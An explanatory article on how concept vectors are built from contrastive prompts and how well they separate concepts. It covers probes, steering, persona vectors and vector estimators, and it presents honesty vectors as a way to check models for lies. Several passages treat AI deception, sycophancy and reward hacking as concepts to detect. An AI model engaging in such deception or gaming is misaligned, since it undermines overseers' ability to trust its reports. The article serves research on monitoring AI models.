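# Concept vectors from contrastive prompts: how they are built and how well they separate concepts

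## Hidden activations and the idea of a concept direction

A concept vector is a list of numbers that researchers use to detect a concept, such as honesty or formality, inside a language model. The model turns text into long lists of numbers, and the concept vector gives one direction in which those numbers can change. Text that expresses the concept should move the numbers one way along that direction, and text that expresses the opposite should move them the other way. Researchers usually obtain the vector by running contrasting prompts through the model and comparing the results. They can then use it to measure how strongly the concept is present in a new text, or add it to the model's numbers during writing to shift the output toward the concept. This work is called representation engineering, or sometimes activation engineering or activation steering.

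Much of the interest in concept directions comes from AI safety. If honesty has a direction that a program can read, an overseer could check a model for lies without trusting what it writes. The literature has grown fast. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 130 papers, over 100 of them less than a year old. The vectors have also become cheap to build. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built them for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts from two million machine-written stories, which cost about $500 to generate. It is harder to determine how well such vectors separate the concepts they are named after, and the answer depends on what the numbers in the vectors represent.

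### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, called its embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network, which then processes each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how both parts update the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token. Each part computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added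 so far. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into a score for each possible next token.

A hidden activation is the content of the residual stream for one token at one layer. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 360 hidden activations. Each activation is a list of numbers, with 1,600 in GPT-2-XL, a small model by present standards, and up to tens of thousands in large models. A list of 1,600 numbers fixes a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, much as two numbers fix a point on a map. Lengths and angles in that space follow the same formulas as in two or three dimensions. Because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, the activation at the last token of a prompt can reflect the whole prompt, so researchers often record only that one.

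The individual numbers in the list have no special status. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. All 1,600 numbers would change, but the angle between any two activations would stay the same. This is a good reason to look for concepts in directions rather than individual entries, and to look for them in the residual stream. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that inside the attention part, distortions that change the angles can also leave a model's behavior unchanged, so an angle measured there may only reflect how the model happens to store its weights.

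### Projection, probes and steering in three numbers

If a model's activations held only three numbers, its concept vector for honesty might be (3, 0, 4). The length of this vector is the square root of 9 + 0 + 16, which is 5. Dividing the vector by its length gives (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has the same direction and a length of 1.

Now suppose an honest answer produces the activation (2, 1, 2). To project it on the honesty direction, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products:

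0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8

A lie that produces the activation (2, 1, −2) gets a score of 1.2 + 0 − 1.6 = −0.4. Projection reduces each activation to a single score and discards any component at right angles to the direction. Here, the middle entry doesn't affect the score.

Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the length of the activation. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular directions, to 1 for identical directions. Both activations have length 3, so the honest answer scores about 0.93 and the lie about −0.13. Doubling every number in an activation doubles its projection but does not change its cosine similarity, so the two measures can rank the same texts differently. Scherbakov and colleagues use cosine similarity, while others use the projection.

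What counts as a large cosine depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 1,600 dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, with a typical cosine of about 0.025, positive or negative (one divided by the square root of 1,600). A cosine of 0.3 would be very unlikely to arise by chance in that space, though it would be unremarkable in three dimensions.

A linear probe is a classifier that compares the projection with a threshold. With the threshold halfway between the two scores, at 1.2, the probe labels the first activation honest and the second dishonest. Steering changes an activation by adding a multiple of the direction to it. Adding twice the unit vector to the lie's activation turns (2, 1, −2) into (3.2, 1, −0.4), which projects to 1.6, so the probe now labels it honest. In a real model, the later layers would then compute from the altered activation. Adding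 the vector is certain to raise the score, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the model then writes something more honest.

The example uses one vector for both probing and steering, as papers often do. Yao and colleagues object that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object. Suppose we record the third entry of every activation in units ten times smaller, which makes its value ten times larger. The third entry of the steering vector, the step from a lie to an honest answer, also becomes ten times larger, but the probe's third weight must shrink to a tenth to keep its scores the same. The probe and the steering vector can share one list of numbers only once someone has chosen how to measure lengths and angles, and papers seldom state that choice.

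### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes that honesty has a direction, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. In a 2024 essay, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis from a strong one. In the weak form, some or many of the features that a network uses are directions in its activation space, while in the strong form all or the vast majority are. ("Feature" here means roughly the same as "concept", a property that researchers try to measure or change.) Smith judged the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, because finding linear features, however many, doesn't show how the network stores the rest. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) reaches much the same conclusion.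 The strong form also has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

A concept vector for honesty needs only the weak form, and only for honesty. The trouble with the weak form is that hardly anything could refute it. As Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out, a defender can answer every failure by saying that this feature was never one of the "some". They would replace the slogan with a claim about one feature at a time. Fix a model, a place inside it, a feature and a distribution of texts. The feature is linearly represented there if a weighted sum of the activation's entries, plus a constant, predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. (A feature with several values may need several such sums.)

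Their survey describes a case in which probe accuracy depended on how the feature was defined. Researchers trained a small model on records of Othello games and used linear probes to read the state of the board from its activations. Probes trained to distinguish black stones from white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes trained to distinguish "my" stones from "yours" reached 99%. The activations contained the board state, but the black and white labels did not match how the model represented it. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

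Papers tend to conflate the claim that an observer can read a feature from the activations with the claim that the model uses that feature to produce its output. Lee and colleagues also separate these claims. A successful probe supports only the first.

A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 directions at exact right angles to one another, and a language model presumably deals with many more concepts than that. The space has room for far more directions if they only need to be nearly at right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation* (2026) shows mathematically that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout must be able to recover each one.

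### From word vectors to representation engineering

The idea that meanings have directions is older than today's language models. Earlier systems gave each word a single fixed vector, and Mikolov and colleagues found that adding and subtracting these vectors could solve analogies. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) describes the famous example in which subtracting the vector for "Man" from "King" and adding "Woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Queen". The arithmetic was less reliable than this example suggests. With GloVe, a later set of word vectors, it solved 75% of the analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

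In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on each hidden layer of image networks without changing the networks themselves. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the raw input got 99% of the validation images wrong, and a probe on the last block got 31% wrong. Later layers cannot contain more information about a photograph than its pixels do, but they hold it in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. In language models, probes and steering tend to work best in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open problem.

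*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that lets the user choose the concept. To study stripes, an analyst collects pictures of striped things (in some experiments 30, from a search engine) and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the network's activations for the two sets. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary. The method then measures the share of zebra photographs for which a tiny step along the stripes vector would raise the network's score for "zebra". Kim and colleagues also noticed that a random collection of pictures yields a vector too, a problem that remains. They therefore retrained each vector, typically 500 times against fresh random pictures, and kept only concepts whose scores stayed consistent across these runs.

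Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced steering by simple subtraction to language models in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Their method needed only one pair of prompts. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through a model, subtracted one set of activations from the other, multiplied the difference by a strength coefficient and added it to the residual stream while the model processed a new prompt. After "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, and the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In GPT-2-XL, adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

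*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the field and divided it into reading, which locates a concept in the activations, and control, which changes the activations to change behavior. The paper draws on a school of neuroscience that explains thought by patterns across populations of neurons and pays less attention to the connections between single cells. One of its reading experiments used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Three Llama 2 chat models chose the true answer 32% of the time on average under the standard scoring, which takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Using a truthfulness direction read from the same models to choose answers gave 57 to 61%, depending on the examples used to find the direction. Zou and colleagues concluded that the models often represent the truth even when they do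 not state it. That follows only if the direction tracks truth itself and not something that tends to accompany it. They also warned that a direction that works well for reading may not work for control.

Sparse autoencoders, the best-known alternative to concept vectors, learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations without being given any concepts, and researchers then work out what each direction represents. Researchers building a concept vector choose the concept first, so they can miss concepts they didn't think of, but they don't have to search a dictionary for the one they want.

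### The pipeline

For a vector meant to tell a concept from its opposite, the work comes down to five steps.

1. Write contrasts. Researchers write or generate texts for the two poles, for example an instruction to answer honestly and an instruction to lie, each followed by the same question.
2. Record activations. They run every text through the model and save the residual stream at one or more layers, either at a single token or as an average over many.
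3. Compute a direction. The simplest choice is the difference in means, the average activation on one pole minus the average on the other.
4. Set a threshold. They project labeled examples on the direction and choose the score above which a text counts as expressing the concept.
5. Test. They score texts that played no part in the earlier steps, preferably from other sources and on other subjects. Zou and colleagues would add three interventions: push activations along the direction and watch the behavior, remove the direction and see what the model can no longer do, then put it back and see whether the ability returns.

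## Writing the contrastive prompts

A difference in means includes every average difference between the two sets of texts, including unintended ones. If the honest texts tend to be longer than the deceptive ones, the honesty vector will partly measure length. Much of the skill in building a concept vector is therefore in writing texts that differ in little besides the concept.

Wehner and colleagues found that most papers take their texts from existing datasets and use the labels to sort them. Other researchers write texts by hand or have a language model generate them. Generated texts can cover concepts that have no dataset, but they can contain the model's biases and errors. Researchers can derive both poles from the same examples, which gives contrastive pairs, or collect two unrelated sets. Wehner and colleagues generally prefer pairs, though pairs are hard to obtain for some concepts.

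Writing prompts in pairs helps because the two texts in a pair can share a subject. If both are about the Louvre, the Louvre contributes equally to both averages and largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Pairing does not affect the calculation of a difference in means, since subtracting within each pair and then averaging gives the same vector as averaging each pole and then subtracting.

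Five designs recur in the literature. Here they are with invented examples, all for honesty.

| Design | Honest pole | Dishonest pole | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite instructions | "Answer honestly. Where is the Louvre? It is in Paris." | "Answer dishonestly. Where is the Louvre? It is in Paris." | The question and the answer |
| Opposite answer letters | "Would you lie to win a bet? (A) No (B) Yes", followed by "(A)" | The same question, followed by "(B)" | Everything except the last letter |
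| True and false statements | "The Louvre is in Paris." | "The Louvre is in Rome." | The subject and the form of the sentence |
| Trait prompts | "Be candid with the user", then the model's own reply to a question | "Mislead the user", then the model's own reply to that question | The question |
| Matched stories | A shopkeeper finds a customer's wallet and returns it | The shopkeeper finds the wallet and denies having seen it | The characters, the setting and the opening events |

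### Instructions, statements and answer letters

Zou and colleagues used pairs of opposite instructions to study what they call functions, which are processes a model carries out, such as lying. They took questions and answers from a general instruction-following dataset, with no labels for honesty, and made two versions of each by putting a different instruction in front. They cut each answer off after every token and recorded the activation there, so a ten-token answer gives ten matched pairs of activations. The answer is identical in both versions, so any difference between the paired activations must come from the instruction, whose effect attention carries forward.

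That is a tight control, but it leaves unclear what the vector represents. A model given an instruction to lie, followed by the answer "It is in Paris", has not lied, so the vector may represent having been told to lie rather than lying.

For concepts that a model recognizes in a text, Zou and colleagues used a different template. It presents a text, asks how much of the concept the text contains, and stops just before the model would answer. They read the activation at the prompt's last token. Asking about the concept matters because they found that striking examples alone did not guarantee a strong response. For truthfulness, the texts were questions with right and wrong answers. For one set, they had a Llama 2 model write a false answer to each of six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA.

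Instructions and statements can both yield something called an honesty vector, but the two designs vary different things. Zou and colleagues define a truthful model as one that avoids false statements and an honest model as one that asserts what it believes. A model that sincerely repeats a common misconception is honest and untruthful. True and false statements vary the truth of the text and involve no speaker's beliefs at all, while opposite instructions keep the text fixed and vary what the model is supposed to do with it. (False statements also tend to be less familiar than true ones, so familiarity can leak into the vector.)

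In contrastive activation addition, the two prompts differ in a single token. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions with two options. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with "yes" as option A and "no" as option B. One prompt ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behavior, here accepting correction by developers, and the other prompt ends with the other letter. The researchers recorded the activation at that final letter. They covered seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). People had written most of the questions for an Anthropic evaluation, and GPT-4 wrote the ones for refusal and hallucination.

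Panickssery and colleagues checked whether a single answer letter was enough to express a behavior by letting the model continue writing after it. The model typically went on to justify the choice. After the letter for a sycophantic answer, it gave reasons for agreeing with the user even where it would normally disagree.

The answer letters are the weak point of the design because the vector can capture the difference between A and B along with the behavior. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions, the points always separated by letter, but they separated by behavior only from about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the smaller Llama 2 model, the separation by behavior appeared abruptly between layers 9 and 10. Averaging removes the letter difference only if A and B are the matching answer equally often. If A is the matching answer in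 60% of the pairs, the letter part of the vector is 0.6 × (A − B) + 0.4 × (B − A), which is a fifth of the difference between the letters. Wehner and colleagues therefore advise randomizing the order of the options.

### Persona vectors

Writing hundreds of questions for every concept is slow, so *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) automated the work for character traits such as evil and sycophancy. Given a description of a trait, a capable language model writes pairs of system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. It also writes questions that could bring out the trait and a rubric for scoring the answers. The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers discard answers that don't follow the system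 prompt, average the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers, and take the difference in means.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed this protocol with 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, giving 100 answers per persona. They wanted vectors from models partway through training, which do not yet follow instructions, so they rewrote each system prompt as a description of a character named Alex and each question as a situation. For example, a prompt might describe Alex as someone who wants to cause harm and then mention a neighbor's lost wallet. Their judge checked each answer for coherence as well as for the trait. Early in training, many answers failed one check or the other, and without filtering these out, the difference in means would have been mostly noise.

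*The Assistant Axis* (2026) scaled the procedure to 240 traits, with five pairs of system prompts and 2,400 answers per pole for each trait. It kept only traits for which at least ten pairs of answers differed by 50 points or more on the judge's scale. Which model writes the prompts seems to matter little for steering. *PERSONA* (2026) used several language models to write the contrastive prompts for vectors that steered Llama 3 8B. Prompts from larger models brought small gains on a personality benchmark, but the method did not depend on any one model.

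In this design, only the question stays fixed. The model writes a different answer for each pole, so a cruel answer, for example, may also be shorter, angrier or worded differently. The advantage is that the judge can confirm that the trait is present in the text, which isn't possible when opposite instructions precede a fixed answer.

The prompts also determine which version of a trait the vector captures. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil answers by four motives from a psychologist's list: harm as a means to an end, revenge for wounded pride, moral conviction, and pleasure in cruelty. Wounded pride and moral conviction were rare at every stage of training, which the researchers attribute partly to the prompts. A vector built from those answers can hardly represent harm done out of moral conviction.

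They also built a separate evil vector from each of three kinds of text: descriptions of Alex, dialogues and narratives. Each vector raised the evil score in the other two kinds of text as well, although the dialogue vector had only a weak effect on narratives. On dialogues, the narrative vector raised the score by 25.5 points and the dialogue vector by 18.8, but the scores varied so much between answers that this difference may mean little. The three vectors therefore have something in common, though each brought out somewhat different facets of the trait.

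### Two million matched stories

When a model writes freely, the text is natural, but the researcher controls only the question. Scherbakov and colleagues tried to regain control by having a generator write both texts of a pair from a shared setup. The generator first produces the setup, with a protagonist, a situation and some constraints, and then writes two stories from it with the same cast and sequence of events. One story is for the concept and the other is for its opposite, which the researchers call the antagonist.

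The only human contribution to each of the 1,036 concept pairs is one or two sentences of guidance, which the researchers drafted with help from language models and then finalized. For genuine goal pursuit versus reward hacking (exploiting a scoring system without doing the task), the guidance contrasts an agent that works toward the intended goal with one that finds a way to collect credit without achieving it. The guidance describes the contrast as "about whether one actually solves the problem or just appears to."

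Everything else is multiplication. The researchers crossed each concept pair with five languages (English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German) and ten genres, including diaries, letters, fables, news reports and memos. They used two generator models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and each request returned ten setups with two stories apiece:

5 languages × 10 genres × 2 generators × 10 setups = 1,000 stories per pole

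The 1,036 pairs of concepts, with two poles each, give two million stories, each a few hundred words long. The stories cost 48 cents per pair. Researchers can add a concept without changing the others, so the total cost grows only in proportion to the number of concepts.

The stories are varied so that the vector doesn't capture one language or one kind of writing. Vectors built from the two generators' stories have a cosine of about 0.87 with each other, while a vector built from one language has a cosine of about 0.95 with the vector built from the other four. Changing the generator therefore changes the vector's direction more than changing the language does, which is a good reason to use more than one generator. Naming the concept outright is less of a concern, because for the typical pair none of the stories contains the name of its own pole.

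No generator can make matched stories differ only in the target concept. Two stories can share a setup until the shopkeeper keeps or returns the wallet, but that choice changes what happens next. The customer leaves upset in one version and grateful in the other, so the customer's reaction varies along with the concept.

### A named opposite or an average

Scherbakov and colleagues argue that a concept's vector depends on which opposite it is set against, so they treat the concept and its opposite together as the basic unit. For example, contrasting calm with anxiety gives a vector for that specific contrast, but contrasting calm with the average of many other emotions, most of them unpleasant, gives a vector that mostly follows the general axis from negative to positive feeling.

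Suppose a model represented emotions on two axes, pleasantness and agitation, with calm at (1, −2) and anxiety at (−1, 2). Subtracting anxiety from calm gives (2, −4), which is mainly a drop in agitation. Now add anger at (−2, 2), sadness at (−2, −2) and despair at (−3, −2). The average of these three and anxiety is (−2, 0). Subtracting that average from calm gives (3, −2), which is mainly a rise in pleasantness. A text about a birthday party would score high on this second vector, even if the party was rowdy.

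The result also depends on the list of emotions. Adding four pleasant emotions that average (2, 0) moves the overall average to (0, 0). Calm minus that average is (1, −2), the same direction as calm minus anxiety. The two designs can therefore give the same direction when the list is balanced, but someone has to balance it, and every addition changes all the vectors.

This argument targets *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues built a vector for each emotion from stories and measured it against the mean of all the other emotions. Scherbakov and colleagues also object that a generator writes the stories for each emotion independently, so stories about calm may differ from the rest in topic or style as well as emotion. They argue that removing the directions found in neutral text reduces this problem but does not eliminate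 it.

There is still a good case for subtracting an average, because many concepts have no opposite. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) builds vectors for concepts such as Jupiter and San Francisco by adapting a method that Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, described in 2025. Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, recorded the activation at the last token, and subtracted the average activation over 100 assorted words, such as "gondola" and "knowledge". Some subtraction is necessary because activations share a large common component, which would otherwise dominate every cosine similarity.

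Wybitul and colleagues also wanted to avoid artefacts of particular prompts. They used an average over 100 words, which doesn't depend on any single wording, instead of the more traditional pair "I talk about weddings" and "I don't talk about weddings". Both sentences in that pair mention weddings, so subtracting one from the other can cancel much of the topic and leave behind the word "don't".

The vectors do carry meaning. The researchers generated images whose activations in Gemma 3 4B, a model that takes both text and images, pointed in the same direction as a word's vector. They then asked GPT-5 what the images showed. With a hint about the category, GPT-5 identified more than half of the animals, even in images made from layer 1 vectors.

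The choice between a named opposite and an average depends on what the vector is for. A named opposite works well for checking whether an answer is honest or deceptive, because the vector measures that contrast and little else. It works less well for detecting whether a text is about calm at all. A score near the middle of a calm–anxiety vector could mean that the text expresses neither or both, and a rise in the score could mean more calm or just less anxiety. An average works better for topics and objects, provided that the researchers state what went into it.

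Risk-taking shows how far the choice of contrast can split a single label. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built risk vectors in nine ways for each of four open models, keeping the arithmetic the same where they could. The contrasts fell into four families:

- instructions for a particular game, such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible"
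- the model's own choices in the game, with no written contrast at all
- descriptions of people who like or avoid risk
- general personality profiles that never mention risk

The families two vectors came from explained 60% of the variation in how closely the vectors aligned, while the choice of model explained 0.6%. Vectors from personality descriptions changed how the models described themselves in questionnaires but not how they played. Vectors from the models' own choices did roughly the reverse, and the two groups of vectors were nearly at right angles. These results cover one concept in four fairly small models, but they support the claim that a label such as "risk-taking" specifies a direction only once someone has written down both poles.

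### How much the pairs contribute

If the contrast does so much to determine the direction, the method that turns activations into a vector might matter less than it appears to. One way to test this is with Contrast-Consistent Search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) to identify what a model represents as true without labels. The method completes each question with both possible answers and rescales the activations for each answer separately, so that the answer words alone no longer distinguish them. It then trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities that add up to 1, with one high and the other low.

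Most of the accuracy of Contrast-Consistent Search comes from the contrastive pairs, although its training rule attracted most of the attention. The full method reached an average accuracy of 71.2%. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Applied to the differences within the pairs, PCA reached 69.2%. Guessing would get about half of such questions right, so PCA kept about nine-tenths of the full method's gain over guessing. The two-point gap between the methods is smaller than the standard deviation of either method's results.

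A line of algebra shows why PCA does so well. Project both versions of a question on some direction, and call the scores x and y. After the rescaling, each averages zero over the dataset, so the variance of the difference is

Var(x − y) = mean of x² + mean of y² − 2 × mean of xy

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, and the last term increases the total when x and y have opposite signs. A direction with large variance therefore gives the two answers opposite scores that are far from zero. Contrast-Consistent Search trains its probe for the same two properties. PCA selects for them without any special rule when the data come in pairs of contradictory answers.

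This works only if truth is the main thing that still varies within the pairs. If another property varied more from pair to pair, PCA would return that property instead.

### A worked pair: flattery and candor

Suppose a researcher wants a vector for flattery versus candor and begins with these two texts:

- Flattery: "Wow, what a gorgeous poem! You are so talented, I loved every line!"
- Candor: "The budget in section 3 leaves out travel, so the total is wrong."

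The texts differ in subject, in punctuation and in whether they address the reader, but these differences are easy to fix by giving both replies the same subject and tone. A harder problem is that the flattering text praises and the candid text criticizes. If every pair follows this pattern, the vector will largely measure approval and will classify a sincere compliment as flattery. Nothing in the first text shows that it is flattery rather than sincere praise, since the poem may be gorgeous.

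What makes a remark flattering is the gap between what the speaker thinks and what the speaker says to please the listener. A better pair therefore states the speaker's opinion and varies only that. Dana asks Lee to read a job application before it goes out:

- Flattery: Lee finds the second page repetitive. Lee tells Dana, "The second page works well. I would send it as it is."
- Candor: Lee finds the second page persuasive. Lee tells Dana, "The second page works well. I would send it as it is."

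The reply is now the same word for word, and the researcher records activations only on its tokens, as Zou and colleagues did with their fixed answers. One imbalance remains. The flattering version contains a low opinion of the work and the candid version a high one, and attention can carry that difference into the reply. A second pair reverses it. Dana has turned down a rival's proposal and asks Lee for a view:

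- Flattery: Lee finds the costs realistic. Lee tells Dana, "You were right to turn it down. The costs do not add up."
- Candor: Lee finds the costs unrealistic. Lee tells Dana, "You were right to turn it down. The costs do not add up."

Here the flatterer has the high opinion. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the difference in opinion should largely cancel in the average, as the answer letters do. The researcher would then write many more pairs on other subjects and in other genres.

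Both flattering replies are also lies, so the vector will probably respond to lies that flatter nobody. Adding more pairs of the same kind will not change that, because flattery differs from candor partly by being dishonest. For a vector that separates flattery from lying in general, the researcher needs to contrast flattery with something other than candor, such as a lie that Dana does not want to hear.

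## From activations to a vector

Running every text through the model produces two sets of activation vectors, one for each pole, and each vector has a thousand or more dimensions. An estimator reduces the two sets to a single direction, and most papers use one of four estimators. These can produce quite different directions from the same activations, mainly because they treat variation among texts of the same pole differently.

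### Difference in means

The simplest estimator subtracts one average from the other:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation over the texts that express the concept, and μ₋ is the average over the texts that express its opposite. The method requires no tuning, and the vector always points from the opposite toward the concept.

A pair whose two activations lie far apart has more influence on this vector than a pair whose activations lie close together. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give every pair the same influence by dividing each difference d by its length before adding:

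v = d₁/|d₁| + d₂/|d₂| + d₃/|d₃| + …

The paper derives this sum as the maximum likelihood estimate when the directions of the differences scatter evenly around one true direction. In its tests on Llama 2, the sum pointed almost the same way as the plain difference in means, even with only six examples. The derivation is therefore useful mostly because it gives an assumption that justifies averaging.

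### The first principal component

Zou and colleagues mostly used PCA, in a recipe with four steps:

1. Subtract the activations within each pair. For a function such as lying, take the honest version minus the dishonest version, then reverse the sign of every other difference. For a concept, pair unlabeled texts at random and subtract.
2. Divide each difference by its length.
3. Run PCA on the differences and keep the first component.
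4. Use labeled examples to decide which end of that component stands for the concept.

Reversing every other sign keeps PCA from removing the honesty direction. PCA normally begins by subtracting the average from every point, as *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) describes. If all the differences run from dishonest to honest, their average is the honesty direction itself, and subtracting it leaves only how the pairs differ from one another.

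Suppose four pairs have the differences (4, 1), (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, −1), where the first entry represents the concept. PCA first centers the differences by subtracting their average, (4, 0), which leaves (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −1). All the remaining variation is in the second entry, so PCA returns a direction at right angles to the concept. Reversing the sign of every other difference instead gives (4, 1), (−4, −1), (4, −1) and (−4, 1). Their average is zero, so centering changes nothing, and PCA returns the concept direction because the first entry has a variance of 16 and the second has a variance of 1.

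Random pairs don't need to be reversed, because about a quarter of them run from one pole to the other and a quarter run the opposite way, so the average difference is near zero. But the other half join two texts from the same pole and contain no contrast.

PCA can also fail when the signs are in order. If the second entries in the example were 5 and −5, their variance would be 25, and PCA would return the direction of the second entry even though it has nothing to do with the concept. The difference in means would still be (4, 0), because 5 and −5 cancel. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a choice between losing the concept with PCA and diluting it with other differences by using a difference in means.

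### Logistic regression and discriminant analysis

Logistic regression trains a classifier and uses its weights as the vector. The classifier turns an activation h into a probability that the text expresses the concept:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to reduce the average of −log p over the concept texts and −log(1 − p) over the opposite texts. Most versions add a penalty proportional to the squared length of w.

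The method is closely related to a difference in means. If w starts at zero and each pole has the same number of texts, all texts have equal weight in the first training step, which is exactly in the direction μ₊ − μ₋. As the fit improves, texts that the classifier already gets right with confidence have little effect, and later steps depend mainly on texts near the boundary. A strong penalty therefore keeps the vector near the difference in means, while a weak one gives texts near the boundary more influence.

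Linear discriminant analysis corrects the difference in means for noise:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The covariance matrix Σ measures how much each entry varies among texts of the same pole and how the entries vary together. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the entries that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept.

Suppose activations have two entries, and the poles differ on average by (2, 2). Within each pole, the first entry has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 9, and the two are uncorrelated. The difference in means points along (1, 1). Discriminant analysis divides each entry of (2, 2) by its variance, which gives (2, 0.22), the same direction as (9, 1).

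One can compare the two directions by projecting the activations from both poles onto each, which gives every text a score. D-prime is the difference between the poles' average scores divided by the standard deviation within a pole. AUROC is the chance that a random concept text scores above a random opposite text, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If the scores within each pole follow a bell curve, AUROC depends only on d-prime.

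| Direction | Gap | Spread | d-prime | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), difference in means | 4 | 3.16 | 1.26 | 0.81 |
| (1, 0), first entry alone | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| (9, 1), discriminant analysis | 20 | 9.49 | 2.11 | 0.93 |

Dropping the second entry works much better than using the difference in means. Discriminant analysis does slightly better still because it keeps the little information in that noisy entry. If both poles follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no direction has a higher AUROC than the one from discriminant analysis, and logistic regression approaches that direction as the number of texts grows.

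### Why the difference in means survives

The difference in means is a poor choice in that example, but people use it in practice partly because they would otherwise have to estimate Σ. For activations of 1,600 numbers, the covariance matrix has about 1.3 million distinct entries, and a researcher may have only 256 texts. With fewer texts than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a constant to its diagonal, but the larger the constant, the closer the resulting direction is to the difference in means. Logistic regression has a related problem because, with so few texts, many weight vectors classify the training set perfectly, and the penalty determines which one it returns.

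The other reason concerns changing activations instead of sorting them. Scherbakov and colleagues cite a theoretical guarantee from Belrose, who argued in a 2023 post on EleutherAI's blog that editing along the difference in means is optimal in the worst case. Nobody knows which weighted sum of the entries the later layers use to detect the concept. Suppose the weights are (−1, 2). In the example above, this sum is higher for the concept texts by −1 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 2 on average, so it carries some information about the concept. Adding the discriminant vector (9, 1) to an activation changes the sum by −9 + 2 = −7, which moves it away from the concept. Adding (1, 1), which points along the difference in means, changes the sum by −1 + 2 = 1, which moves it toward the concept.

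This holds for any weighted sum w. The average gap between the poles on that sum is w·(μ₊ − μ₋), which is also the amount by which adding μ₊ − μ₋ raises it, so a positive gap always means an increase. Adding a vector in any other direction can lower a sum whose gap is positive. The same property helps with erasing a concept, because removing the component along the difference in means makes the two averages equal, and then no logistic regression can fit those texts better than a constant guess. The guarantee for adding the vector covers only the sign of the effect, not its size, and it assumes that the later layers use the concept through a weighted sum.

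### The estimators on real activations

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) contains the broadest comparison of detection scores. It covers 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 replies that included the concept, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary replies to other instructions. The test texts included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. The AUROCs below are averaged over two layers in each model.

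| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Logistic regression | 0.940 |
| A language model asked to rate the text | 0.929 |
| Word counts, without any activations | 0.914 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.712 |
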